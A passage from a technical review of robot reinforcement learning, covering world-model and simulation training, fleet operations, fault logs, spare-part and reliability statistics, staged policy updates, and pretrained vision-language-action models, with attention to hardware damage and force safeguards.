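| Training method | Completed the task | Completed it without hitting the box |
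|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 20% | 10% |
| Copying demonstrations, plus a barrier filter | 18% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety limit but no video model | 40% | 36% |
| Video model without a safety limit (WoVR) | 66% | 22% |
| *SafeDojo* | 76% | 70% |

WoVR's policy hit the box in two thirds of its successful attempts. A robot that practises in a video model can apparently become capable and still cause damage, unless its training also accounts for collisions. *SafeDojo*'s large lead on the real robot comes from only 50 trials per method and one type of obstacle.

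The contact estimate also indicates only whether contact occurs. It treats a light brush the same as a hard blow, so a robot can't learn from it how firmly to push a plug. Errors also build up over long predictions because each new group of frames starts from the model's previous output. Paxton (2026) adds in *Ep#101* that training entirely inside a powerful world model is often too expensive.

### Simulation or the real robot

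Researchers disagree about where robots should do the rest of their learning. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn as language models did, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Vedder argues that people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task, and proposes turning real scenes into conventional physics simulations, practising there and then returning to the robot.

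Companies are already building tools for this. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many controllable simulations, so that developers can find failures before they occur on the hardware. The announcement followed the company's acquisition of the simulation company SceniX and describes plans as much as results.

Humanoid trains its manipulation policies on real robots rather than in simulation. The company argues that accurately modelling grippers, objects and their contact is hard to repeat across many workplaces. Practising on the robot removes the gap between simulation and reality, and the same training can continue after customers receive the robots.

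Humanoid's policies routinely reach 100% success in simulated copies of its workspaces, and on one task the rewards in simulation and on the robot rose at a similar rate. The company interprets this as evidence that more robot time will bring real performance to 100%, but it could equally be a reason to do more of the practice in simulation, at least for tasks that someone has already modelled. Humanoid develops its learning methods in simulation, and its system can collect practice data from simulated and real robots in the same run.

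The evidence so far supports simulation more clearly for walking than for handling objects. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, recounts how the company Figure transferred a walking policy trained in simulation to its humanoid without changes, but notes that the approach works less well for many other tasks. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), the robotics entrepreneur Nikita Rudin argues that even walking is far from solved and that adding cameras makes transfer much harder.

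The cost of failure should also influence the choice. A fall can destroy an expensive humanoid, and its leg movements are relatively easy to model, so early walking practice belongs in simulation. A missed grasp in a bin of soft objects does little damage and is hard to simulate, so a force-limited arm can reasonably practise on real objects. When a robot inserts a graphics card, the contact is hard to model and the parts are expensive, so a laboratory could train the approach to the socket in simulation and practise only the last few millimetres on the real robot, using scrap cards and a replaceable socket.

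## Running many robots for weeks

A researcher can stand beside one robot as it practises, stopping and restarting it as needed, but this is impractical when a laboratory runs several robots day and night. A fleet needs automatic stops, a routine for inspection and repair, and a way to tell learning apart from changes in the hardware. It also adds the risk that a bad policy update can reach every robot at once.

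### Seven arms and one operator

Ibarz and colleagues ran Google's seven grasping arms around the clock with one operator. The bins and command checks described earlier helped make this possible.

If N robots each need help r times an hour and each visit takes t hours, one operator is busy for a fraction N × r × t of the time. For example, if each of seven robots needs a five-minute visit every two hours, the operator is busy 29% of the time. With 24 robots, the operator would be busy all the time, and stuck robots would have to wait their turn well before the number got that high. Each robot therefore has to stop itself when something goes wrong, or it may keep pushing until someone arrives.

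Reducing how often people have to visit the robots helps as much as hiring people. Ibarz and colleagues recommend finding the root cause of every intervention and adding a safeguard against it. They also recommend checking samples of the data during a run. In their case, the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, so the robots kept wearing out their grippers while recording very dark images of doubtful use.

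### AutoRT's robots in office buildings

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used 53 Google DeepMind robots to collect about 77,000 trials in four office buildings over seven months. At the busiest times, more than 20 robots ran at once. Each had one arm on a wheeled base. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed tasks. A language model then rejected unsuitable tasks and assigned the rest to a scripted picking program, a learned policy or a person with a remote control.

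The script ran about 95% of the trials and succeeded in 21% of them. So the fleet was collecting data for later training more than it was learning during the trials, but the operating problems were much the same as they would be for a fleet that learned as it ran.

One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch because they moved less. Every robot had a physical emergency stop button and paused if the force on its joints crossed a threshold. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Staff removed objects that a robot couldn't handle safely.

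The automatic pause triggered by the force threshold has to handle impacts, because someone watching five robots can look closely at only one at a time, and a collision is over before a person can react. The button is for trouble that lasts several seconds, such as a robot dragging a tablecloth.

AutoRT also had written rules for choosing tasks, which Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. It begins with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot must, in order of priority, not injure a person, protect itself, and obey orders. Asimov put obedience before self-protection, but the team swapped them because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robot. Other rules prohibit tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical devices. The robot also may not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms.

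These rules helped, but they let many bad tasks through. The team reviewed 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of these and missed 14. All 14 came from a prompt for creative and complex movements under human remote control, and the operators refused to carry them out. The filter also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which is a much less serious mistake. In scenes set up to provoke unsafe proposals, including the rules at both steps raised the share of safe and feasible tasks from 15% to 83%. About one in six tasks was still unsafe or infeasible, so the force limits have to be set on the assumption that some bad tasks will reach the robot.

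### Ninety-six robots sharing one policy

Newer fleets update their policy while the robots work. *SOP* (2026) describes robots that stream their experience to a central computer and receive new versions of a shared vision-language-action model. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots, and the policy's success rate averaged 95% across eight tasks.

The largest of these fleets, with 96 two-armed robots, appears in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI. Practice on the fleet raised the success rate for packing a phone into its box from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

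The team published an unusually detailed fault log for a run that lasted just under seven hours, excluding a lunch break. The robots completed 9,834 episodes and had 30 faults, which affected 22 of the robots. Computing or network problems, such as a computer running out of memory, caused 19 of the faults. Nine began in the hardware, including joints, batteries and sensors, and in the other two the robot wasn't ready to run. Counting every fault as damage would therefore overstate the hardware problems by a factor of about three.

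Faults cost only 1.3% of the fleet's working time, because the software restarted each affected robot separately. If the whole system had to restart after every fault, the share of time left for practice would be

1 / (1 + Nλt)

where N is the number of robots, λ the rate of faults per robot and t the restart time. With 96 robots, the measured fault rate and a five-minute restart, this gives 81%. With 1,024 robots it falls to 29%. Stopping everything for each fault thus becomes less affordable as a fleet grows.

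Restarting a robot after a fault creates a hazard because the policy runs on remote servers. A command calculated before the fault can arrive after the restart, when the robot is in a different position. The software therefore labels every command with the ID of the process that requested it, and the restarted robot discards commands requested by the process that ran before the restart.

This log is the best available record of a large fleet's working day, but one day is too short to show much about wear. Humanoid's training runs lasted three to five days, so most of the evidence about months of operation comes from the older Google fleets.

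### Inspection, logs and hidden faults

Regular inspection catches damage before the next episode makes it worse. *CostNav* (2025) cites the routine of a company that runs delivery robots on city streets. Every morning, before sending the robots out, employees clean them, do scheduled maintenance and run diagnostic tests. If a robot breaks down on its route, a nearby employee repairs or collects it.

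Software can do part of this work. The organisers of the Real Robot Challenge ran seven sturdier versions of TriFinger without supervision, and *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) reports that each robot tested itself after every run. A useful self-test might move each joint along a fixed path and compare the motor current with last week's. A rising current suggests more friction, and a joint that lags when it changes direction may have a worn gear.

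Automatic recovery can hide strain, however. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a station that tests policies without a person present. It ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed only three human interventions. But a closer look at 50 episodes found that many had motor failures caused by harsh contact with the scene. The station repeats such trials and leaves the failed attempts out of the scores. This makes success rates easier to compare, but a policy that slams into a sink can score as well as a gentle one, and the repeated trials add wear. A laboratory should report these failures next to the success rate. To prevent them, *AutoEval* suggests a more compliant controller.

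A good log entry records the robot, the policy version, the first fault, the peak force, the repair and the time lost. Identifying the robot matters because faults cluster. In the 96-robot run, the nine hardware faults occurred on only six robots. Some robots succeeded in most of their episodes while others failed in most of theirs, although they all drew on a shared policy. The cause could be the robot, its camera or the way someone arranged the scene, and it is worth finding before the robot repeats the failure for a week.

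Software can also alert a supervisor to failures. *ARMADA* (2025) presents a detector that is nearly 95% accurate on real robots and substantially reduces the need for supervision. But its ability to predict failures is limited, so it is better at alerting a supervisor than at preventing a collision. Errors also add up in large fleets. At the 96-robot fleet's pace of 24 episodes a minute, misjudging 5% of episodes would produce more than one mistake a minute.

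### When worn grippers distort the results

Wear can spoil an experiment well before it breaks any parts. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes an earlier Google fleet of 6 to 14 arms. After several months of grasping, the grippers had worn unevenly and differed visibly in shape.

Ibarz and colleagues later found that the best policy from that project was sensitive to finger wear. Its performance dropped by 5% in as few as 800 grasps on one robot. An arm that grasps twice a minute would make that many in under seven hours. If a researcher tested one policy in the morning and an equally good one in the evening, the second could look worse only because the fingers had worn. Fitting new fingers between the tests could make the second look better. Legged robots also change over time, and Ibarz and colleagues report that in extreme cases a walking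 policy stops working within a few weeks.

The remedy is to run both policies on the same robots during the same period, in random order, so that wear, lighting and battery level affect both about equally. Running each policy on its own robot would work less well, because one gripper may be more worn than the other.

Humanoid applies this idea during training. It runs a frozen policy, usually the one from before reinforcement learning began, in about 10% of episodes and uses those episodes only for monitoring. This exposed the misleading run mentioned earlier, in which the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much. In a successful run, the trained policy came to clearly outperform the frozen one.

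Using only 10% of episodes keeps most of the robot time for learning, but it makes the comparison less precise. For a task scored as success or failure, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the success rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of episodes under each policy. With a success rate of 70% and 1,000 episodes split 900 to 100, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. An even split would reduce it to 5.7. Keeping the 10% share and narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 3,600 episodes.

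The frozen policy can also help detect wear. If its success rate falls across many robots, something has changed in the hardware or the surroundings, and it makes sense to inspect the grippers before continuing. But a policy in training, unlike the frozen one, can adapt to worn fingers, so part of its lead over the frozen policy may disappear when someone fits new ones. Repeating the comparison after a repair would show whether it does.

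### How many breakages to expect

A failure rate that seems low for one robot can mean daily repairs in a large fleet. Suppose each robot breaks once per 1,000 hours of operation. Fifty robots running continuously accumulate 1,200 robot-hours a day, so the laboratory should expect 1.2 breakages a day. At *ROBEL*'s rate of about one broken motor per 480 hours, it should expect about 2.5 broken motors a day.

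Spare parts have to cover bad weeks as well as average ones. If breakages are independent and happen at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k breakages) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

where m is the expected number. At 1.2 a day, m is 8.4 for a week. A laboratory that restocks weekly and keeps 8 spares would have enough in only 54% of weeks. It would need 13 to have enough in 95% of them.

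The same formula gives the time needed to show that a robot is reliable. At a breakage rate λ, the chance of no breakages in T hours is e^(−λT). For a rate of one per 1,000 hours, this chance falls to 5% when T is about 3,000 hours. If a fleet runs for 3,000 robot-hours without a breakage, then with 95% confidence its rate is below one per 1,000 hours. If something breaks, the test has to run longer.

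| Breakages during the test | Robot-hours needed | Days with 50 robots | Days with one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.0 | 198 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 5.2 | 262 |

A robot has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that breaks every 2,000 hours on average lasts twice as long as the target requires, but has only a 22% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a breakage.

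*Real Robot Challenge* (2021) reports almost no hardware or software failures during hundreds of hours of unsupervised operation. Even 500 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below one per 167 hours. Fleets also tend to accumulate hours slowly. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) took 24 months to collect 9,527 hours of training experience on 23 waste-sorting robots, which would have taken only 17 days if the robots had run continuously.

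The calculation also assumes that the failure rate doesn't change with age. Fifty new robots can complete 3,000 hours in two and a half days, but parts that last for months won't wear out in that time. In the endurance test described earlier, TriFinger's timing belt lasted 79 days. Some robots therefore need to run for as long as the laboratory plans to use them.

### When one update reaches every robot

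Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for loose screws but not for errors in a policy that the robots share. If an update teaches the policy to twist the wrist too hard, every robot will start doing so at about the same time.

Suppose one update in 100 has a fault that breaks half of a 50-robot fleet before anyone stops it. On average, the fleet loses a quarter of a robot per update, the same as if each robot independently had a 0.5% chance of breaking at each update. But independent breakages would arrive one or two at a time, while the bad update breaks 25 robots together. Thirteen spares would be plenty for independent breakages but would replace only about half of the robots broken by the bad update.

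Updates also weaken the evidence from past operation, because 3,000 hours without a breakage under last week's policy don't show that this week's policy is safe. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the servers received a new policy every 500 training steps. If a run used all 10,000 steps in its training schedule, a new version would arrive about every 23 minutes, and the 96 robots would use each one for only about 36 robot-hours. Protection against a bad update therefore has to come mainly from force limits and other safeguards that the update can't change.

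New versions can be worse. When the same team trained with only eight robots, the success rate at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In an earlier stage that used human corrections, training on a single robot cut the success rate at assembling a stool from 63% to under 2%. These figures measure success, not damage, but a robot that usually fails at its task will often touch things in ways nobody intended.

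Releasing an update to a few robots first limits how many a faulty update can break. A fault that breaks a robot every 10 robot-hours on average would cause about five breakages in the first hour across 50 robots. If only two robots receive the update and run it for eight hours, the laboratory can lose at most those two, and has an 80% chance of seeing at least one breakage before the wider release. The other 48 robots keep the old policy, which provides a comparison over the same period.

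A small trial like this will usually miss rarer faults. If a fault breaks a robot every 100 robot-hours, the chance of seeing it falls to 15%. Force stops are more informative because they happen more often. Suppose the old policy triggers a force stop in 1% of episodes, and five robots complete 300 episodes in total with the new one. If the update doesn't change the rate, the laboratory would expect three stops. If it rejects any update with seven or more, it will wrongly reject about 3% of harmless updates and catch 79% of those that triple the rate. At four minutes per episode, this takes 20 robot-hours.

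The trial group should include worn robots as well as new ones, since an update may be harmless to one and damage the other. Software companies already release updates in stages. The argument for doing the same with robots is based on this arithmetic, not on a published comparison of damage with and without staged releases. The main drawback is delay. If a fleet is meant to get a new policy every 23 minutes, its operators can't test each one for hours, so they have to update less often or accept more risk.

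### When to pause the whole fleet

Pausing every robot for every fault wastes too much time, but waiting for proof that faults share a cause can allow more robots to be damaged. The rules below follow from the reasoning above, and each laboratory would need to adjust them to fit its own records.

| Event | Robots to stop |
|---|---|
| One robot crosses a force limit or loses its connection | That robot |
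| Several robots on the same computer or power supply fail together | All robots that share it |
| Force stops rise sharply after an update | All robots with that update |
| Two robots break in the same hour | The whole fleet, until someone has compared the faults |
| An emergency stop or force monitor fails its test | All robots that rely on it |
| The frozen policy gets worse across the fleet | The whole fleet, after the current episodes, for inspection |

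The rule about two breakages in an hour loses little robot time. If a fleet of 50 robots has an average of 1.2 independent breakages a day, two would happen in an hour by chance only about once every five weeks. Pausing the fleet for an hour each time would lose 50 of roughly 41,000 robot-hours.

If robots develop a fault after a policy update, the laboratory can restart a few undamaged ones with the previous policy. If they run normally, the update is the likely cause. If they develop the same fault, the cause is more likely something else the robots share, such as weak gears from the same batch or screws that loosen after the same number of hours.

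## Pretrained robot models that practise on real hardware

The 96 robots that learned to pack phones shared a VLA that succeeded in 79.2% of attempts before they started practising. Starting with a competent policy should prevent much of the erratic movement early in training, but it also makes longer runs and harder tasks practical, which also cause wear.

### From copying people to practising

A vision-language-action model (VLA) first learns by copying people, which is called behaviour cloning. Operators move robots by remote control while software records the camera images, the instruction and the commands. Training then adjusts the model until it produces similar commands from similar images. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that Physical Intelligence pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. The team then trained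 it on demonstrations of one task before it began to practise.

Many VLAs generate movements by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several steps into a plausible sequence of commands, called a chunk. Humanoid's chunks cover two seconds at 30 commands a second, and the robot normally carries out only the first 200 milliseconds before the model produces a new chunk. Different random numbers produce different chunks, so the robot varies its behaviour even if nobody adds noise to its motors. Most variations resemble movements that people demonstrated.

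Copying also supplies early successes to learn from. A robot that succeeds in 1% of attempts fails about 9,900 times before it collects 100 successes, while one that starts at 78% fails about 28 times. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that practice only has to refine what the VLA can already do, not discover it.

To learn from practice, a robot needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Physical Intelligence points out that a robot trained to copy its own attempts would keep making the same mistakes.

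### Learning from labelled attempts in π∗0.6

In each round of Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, the robots attempt the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 when an attempt ends in success, and a large negative number when it ends in failure.

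The program then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures whether things went better than expected over the next 50 steps:

A = r₀ + r₁ + … + r₄₉ + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps now and 230 after 50 more steps. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If it fumbles and the second prediction is 290 instead, the advantage is −40.

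Actions above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get a negative label. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from practice counts as positive, and human corrections always count as positive. The VLA trains on all the data, including the bad attempts, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is put to work, the software supplies the positive label, and the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

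This keeps exploration close to known behaviour because the model mostly learns to repeat the better actions that it or a person has already taken. Amin and colleagues call the exploration "largely greedy", with new behaviour coming from the policy's randomness and from human corrections. They also retrain from the original pretrained model in each round instead of from the last version, which they found helped limit drift.

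A setting that exaggerates the difference between positive and unlabelled behaviour can undo some of this restraint. High values push actions to the edge of what the model has learned and can cause overly aggressive motions, so the team uses moderate values.

Human corrections can show the robot how to avoid a catastrophic failure or recover from a mistake, but they interrupt the task, and even expert operators don't make them consistently. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, where an operator intervenes only when the robot behaves erratically or is failing. Intervening at that point can save a slipping cup but won't stop a sudden impact.

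### Limiting updates and noise in RL-100

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used small policies, each trained for one skill, instead of a VLA. The policies turn noise into actions through a similar step-by-step process called diffusion, and each starts from 29 to 400 human demonstrations. A robot with only one skill to learn can therefore start competently after a few hours of demonstrations, without a huge pretrained model.

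Most of the improvement came from training on recorded attempts, between rounds of data collection. The program limits how much each update can change the policy by maximising

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a good action more than 20% likelier earns nothing further in that update. The program also estimates how well the new policy would do and rejects it unless the predicted improvement is at least 5%. A short final stage of practice on the robot removes the remaining failures.

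These limits apply to single updates, and small changes add up. Ten successive increases of 20% make an action about six times as likely. Limiting changes in probability also doesn't limit the force a robot applies, because approaching a socket slightly differently can change that force greatly.

Lei and colleagues also cap the random noise used when the policy generates actions. They warn that too much noise could cause safety violations on a physical robot, while too little stops the policy from finding better behaviour. In their simulated door-opening task, the policy learned best with a moderate cap, and learning became unstable without one. On the real robots, they used the moderate cap for skills that need one quick command at a time and a much tighter cap for skills that use chunks of commands. For most skills, the reward also penalised jittery commands.

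Lei and colleagues contrast their approach with SERL and HIL-SERL, which restricted wrist rotation and kept movements close to a plane, partly for safety. They argue that a good starting policy makes such restrictions unnecessary, which matters for pouring and folding. Their experiments support this only in part, because in two of the eight skills, pushing a block and bowling, the policy could move the tool only in two dimensions.

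### Noise and speed in KinetIQ Ascend

In KinetIQ Ascend, Humanoid adds noise at one randomly chosen step while the VLA generates a chunk of actions. The remaining steps tend to pull the result back towards a plausible movement. Nothing would smooth out noise added separately to each motor command. The last step is always free of noise, to reduce jitter. The noise also lets the program calculate how probable each action was, which its learning algorithm requires.

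Humanoid sets the noise to the highest level that doesn't noticeably worsen the policy. This rule is sensible for learning, but it doesn't protect the hardware, because a robot could succeed just as often while hitting the bin harder.

Small variations rarely lead to much faster behaviour, so Humanoid also increases how fast the robot plays back its commands. In one run, the speed rose from 60 commands a second to 75 and then 90. The average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 at the first increase, then recovered with practice before the second. Jumping straight to the top speed would have lowered the reward too far for learning to recover reliably.

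Here, exploration does become rougher for a while after a speed increase. The gripper can't close any faster, so the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has a firm hold, and the robot fails and retries more often. If every movement were 1.5 times as fast, a collision would also carry 2.25 times the energy. The wrist-force safeguard described earlier is therefore most valuable during this period.

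### Bounded corrections to a frozen model

Fang and colleagues left their VLA unchanged and trained a small residual policy to correct its commands. The corrections are limited in size and start at zero. Ten value networks estimate the long-term reward with and without each correction, and the robot applies the correction only if the average estimated benefit is large enough. Otherwise, it carries out the VLA's original command.

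The robot practised eight tabletop tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identified which tasks were possible in the current scene and prioritised those with the lowest recent success rates. It also compared images from before and after each attempt to determine whether the attempt had succeeded.

In a representative six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes and needed a person's help 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. All 30 interventions were for problems with the scene: the robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose (21 cases), the objects were hard to separate (seven), or an object was out of reach (two). The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so the robot cannot yet be left to run overnight.

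Other methods also limit what changes during practice. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) focuses on the hardest part of a task, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. It trains a small policy while the large model stays frozen, and keeps the policy's actions close to those the large model proposes. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports that adapting one block of a VLA can work about as well as adapting all of it. Changing fewer parameters reduces the computation needed for training, but changing one block can still alter the robot's movements a great deal. Only a limit on the correction itself therefore bounds how far the arm departs from the original command.

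### Results, robot time and missing damage reports

| System and task | Practice on the robot | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, picking bearing rings | About 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps, at higher speed |
| Humanoid, handing over bottles | About 3 days | 80% | 98% |
| Humanoid, lifting totes with two arms | About 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% |
| RL-100, eight skills | 97 hours in total | 67.8% on average | 100% |
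| Fang and colleagues, eight tabletop tasks | 6 hours in a representative run | 55% | 71.9% |
| π∗0.6, making espresso | 414 unaided episodes and 429 with corrections | About twice as many failures | Over 90% |

The 100% figure for RL-100 comes from 1,000 successes in 1,000 tests across all skills and two versions of the policy. Most skills had 50 tests per version. A policy that succeeds 50 times in a row could still fail up to about 6% of the time. For towel folding, which had 250 successes, the limit is about 1%. The team's juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

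π∗0.6 improved speed as well as reliability. It more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items completed per hour, and it made espresso for 13 hours straight. Progress wasn't always steady. When it learned to assemble boxes, output fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Each round took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections.

None of these projects reports how many parts broke. Amin and colleagues thank their technicians for "robot maintenance and repair" but don't say what needed repairing. Humanoid says that practising around the clock reveals design problems in the hardware while they are still cheap to fix. In the RL-100 experiments, an operator could stop an attempt early for safety. These stops counted as failures, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

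Lei and colleagues identify two dangers. Pushing the T-shaped block into its slot the wrong way round could fracture the arm's tool. When the arm was removing a squeezed orange, its target pose could jump suddenly between pushing and grasping. The policy had learned these jumps by imitating human demonstrations that contained them. A faster version of the policy made the jumps worse, so the team didn't test it on this task.

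### The idle arm that drifted

In long training runs, Humanoid found that joints not used in the task, such as those of the idle arm or the torso, slowly moved out of place. Its success rates would not have shown this problem.

The cause was how the VLA joins one chunk to the next. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot is still carrying out part of the old one. The software gives this part, called the prefix, to the model as input. During behaviour cloning, the model learns to copy the prefix into the start of its new chunk and continue from there, so that the arm doesn't jerk where the chunks meet.

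Reinforcement learning removed the policy's incentive to copy the prefix into the new chunk. The robot has already carried out the prefix by the time the new chunk is ready, so the copy never reaches the motors, and the reward covers only commands that the robot executes. Without that incentive, the policy began to break the smooth transition between chunks when doing so raised the reward in the short run.

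The errors then fed back. The next prefix comes from the chunk the model has just predicted, so a slightly wrong prediction becomes a slightly unfamiliar input, which makes the following prediction worse. A simple illustration is

eₙ₊₁ = g · eₙ + b

where eₙ is a joint's error after n chunks, b is the new error added by each chunk and g is the share of the old error that carries over. Let b be 0.02 degrees, with five chunks a second. If g is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.2 degrees. If g is 1.02, it reaches about 6 degrees after 20 seconds and keeps accelerating. These values are invented, but they show how an error too small to notice in one chunk can move an arm visibly within an episode.

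In Humanoid's runs, the drift eventually took the inputs so far from anything in the training data that the joints began to oscillate. Training then diverged, meaning updates made the policy worse.

The solution was to add a third term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_policy + λ_V · L_value + λ_prefix · L_prefix

The first term improves the actions, the second trains the value estimate, and the third penalises a chunk that doesn't start with the prefix it received. The λs set the weight of each term. Humanoid applies the third term to every chunk, whether or not the attempt succeeded, because a smooth transition is always desirable. The run stayed stable with this term, whereas without it the copying error rose and fell with the arm's drift.

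Humanoid doesn't report any damage from the drift, but it could cause damage if the idle elbow hit a table without the wrist sensor detecting it, a joint reached the end of its travel, or the oscillations wore out the gears. A laboratory can easily guard against this by recording the normal resting range of each unused joint and stopping the robot when a joint leaves its range.

Reinforcement learning erodes only some of the behaviours it doesn't reward. Humanoid's ring-feeding robot practised only picking, yet it could still place the rings on the conveyor afterwards. The bottle-handing robot still obeyed instructions about which arm to use, although it hadn't practised following them. This is plausibly because breaking the smooth transition brought a short-term gain, while forgetting how to place a ring brought none. If so, the habits to watch are those that make the robot slightly slower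 or less successful.

### What copying people leaves out

Demonstrations seldom show a robot what to avoid. Lei (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a policy that never experiences failure won't learn to avoid bad states. This matters especially for force, because an operator may press a part against a fixture harder than necessary, and the excess force is then recorded as correct behaviour. Humanoid adds that an imitation policy can only react to force after it has been applied.

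Practice fixes this only if excessive force affects the reward. RECAP's reward depends only on time and success, so a robot that twists the coffee holder hard into the machine earns as much as one that does it gently, and slightly more if it finishes sooner. People can mark visible mistakes such as spilled coffee as failures, but a camera doesn't show the load on a gearbox. Humanoid's force stops do affect the reward, as explained earlier.

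Copying can also teach the wrong reason for an action. The operator may act on something they remember or can see from an angle that the robot's cameras don't cover. The model then learns to rely on a visible detail that merely accompanied the real reason. Humanoid warns that such a policy can look perfect in familiar scenes and fail as soon as the detail changes.

Lei and colleagues tested their trained policies in altered conditions without retraining them. Success averaged 90% across six changes, compared with 100% in the original conditions. Pushing the block on a different surface caused no failures, but obstacles on the table reduced success to 80%. When people pulled or tapped the objects during the task, success averaged 96%. These are good results for unfamiliar conditions, but a factory robot making thousands of attempts a day would hit things much more often if its failure rate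 rose from almost zero to one in ten.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar scenes arose during practice. Most interventions followed failures that left a mug or a pair of cubes in an arrangement the training data barely covered, where the VLA was least able to recover. The earlier tests suggest how this could damage hardware, since VLAs kept pressing with more than 100 newtons in deliberately altered scenes.

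### Training against hazards and recognising them

A laboratory can train the policy to avoid collisions. SafeVLA (2025) applies the limit on average cost described earlier to a VLA in simulated homes, and SafeDojo applies the same principle to practice in a learned video model. Neither can replace a force stop on the real robot, and the policy learns to avoid only the events that someone chose to count.

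Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark (2025) tests whether the kinds of models that direct robots recognise physical hazards, with questions partly drawn from hospital injury reports. This is useful for rejecting an unsafe task before the robot moves, but it is a much weaker test of whether the robot will handle objects safely. A model may correctly answer that a glass is fragile while the part that generates movements makes the robot grip it too hard.

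The structure of π∗0.6 shows why a robot model can have knowledge of hazards but still move unsafely. The model generates a short description of the next step, such as picking up the coffee cup, and a separate, faster component produces 50 joint commands a second. Knowledge of hazards can influence which step the robot attempts, but once the gripper touches the cup, only the faster component and the low-level controller can adjust the motion.

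Safeguards should also allow for mistakes in choosing tasks. The vision-language model that Fang and colleagues used picked a feasible task in 96% of test scenes. At that rate, about 18 of their 456 episodes would have started with a task that couldn't work. The consequences were small because the model could choose only from eight tasks that engineers had already approved. AutoRT's robots had a much wider choice, and its filter missed nearly half of the unsuitable proposals.

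### Does pretraining reduce damage per hour?

No published experiment compares breakages per hour with and without pretraining on the same robot and task. The case for it has to rest on the likely causes of damage. A rough model of damage per hour is

D = a · [w + (1 − p) · q]

where a is the number of attempts per hour, w the ordinary wear from each attempt, p the success rate and q the average extra damage from a failure.

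Starting from a pretrained policy raises p. If a policy learning from scratch succeeded in 5% of attempts and a pretrained one in 78%, the pretrained policy would fail about a quarter as often. Pretraining should also reduce w, because movements learned from people reverse direction less often than random ones. These effects make the claim credible for the early phase of learning. But the gain over a good hand-written script may be small. QT-Opt's script failed in 70 to 85% of grasps, while the VLA that Fang and colleagues started with failed in 45% of attempts at different tasks.

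Pretraining could also have the opposite effect on q. An arm moving at random rarely gets as far as locking a coffee holder into an espresso machine. A pretrained arm does so routinely, so its mistakes happen while it is gripping heavy or expensive objects and applying force. It may fail less often, but each failure may cost more.

Improvement brings its own tradeoff, which Humanoid's tote results make it possible to calculate. Episodes became shorter, so the robot made more attempts.

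| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | 157 | 281 |
| Failures per hour | 35 | 3 |
| Damage per hour | 157w + 35q | 281w + 3q |

Practice lowers hourly damage here if a failure does more harm than the wear from about four ordinary lifts. A dropped tote or a hard collision probably does that much harm, but an attempt that runs out of time may not. Either way, damage per tote lifted falls unless the faster movements greatly increase the wear from each lift.

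### Do more hours and broader tasks cancel the gain?

Even if a robot does less damage per hour, more hours of practice can easily offset this. SERL's arm learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes, while Humanoid's ring-feeding robot practised for five days, 360 times as long. Their goals were very different, since Humanoid wanted a fast policy for cluttered bins. Still, Humanoid's damage rate would have to be 360 times lower for the total damage to match. Pretraining makes such long runs worthwhile, so laboratories may use up the hardware it saves by running more practice.

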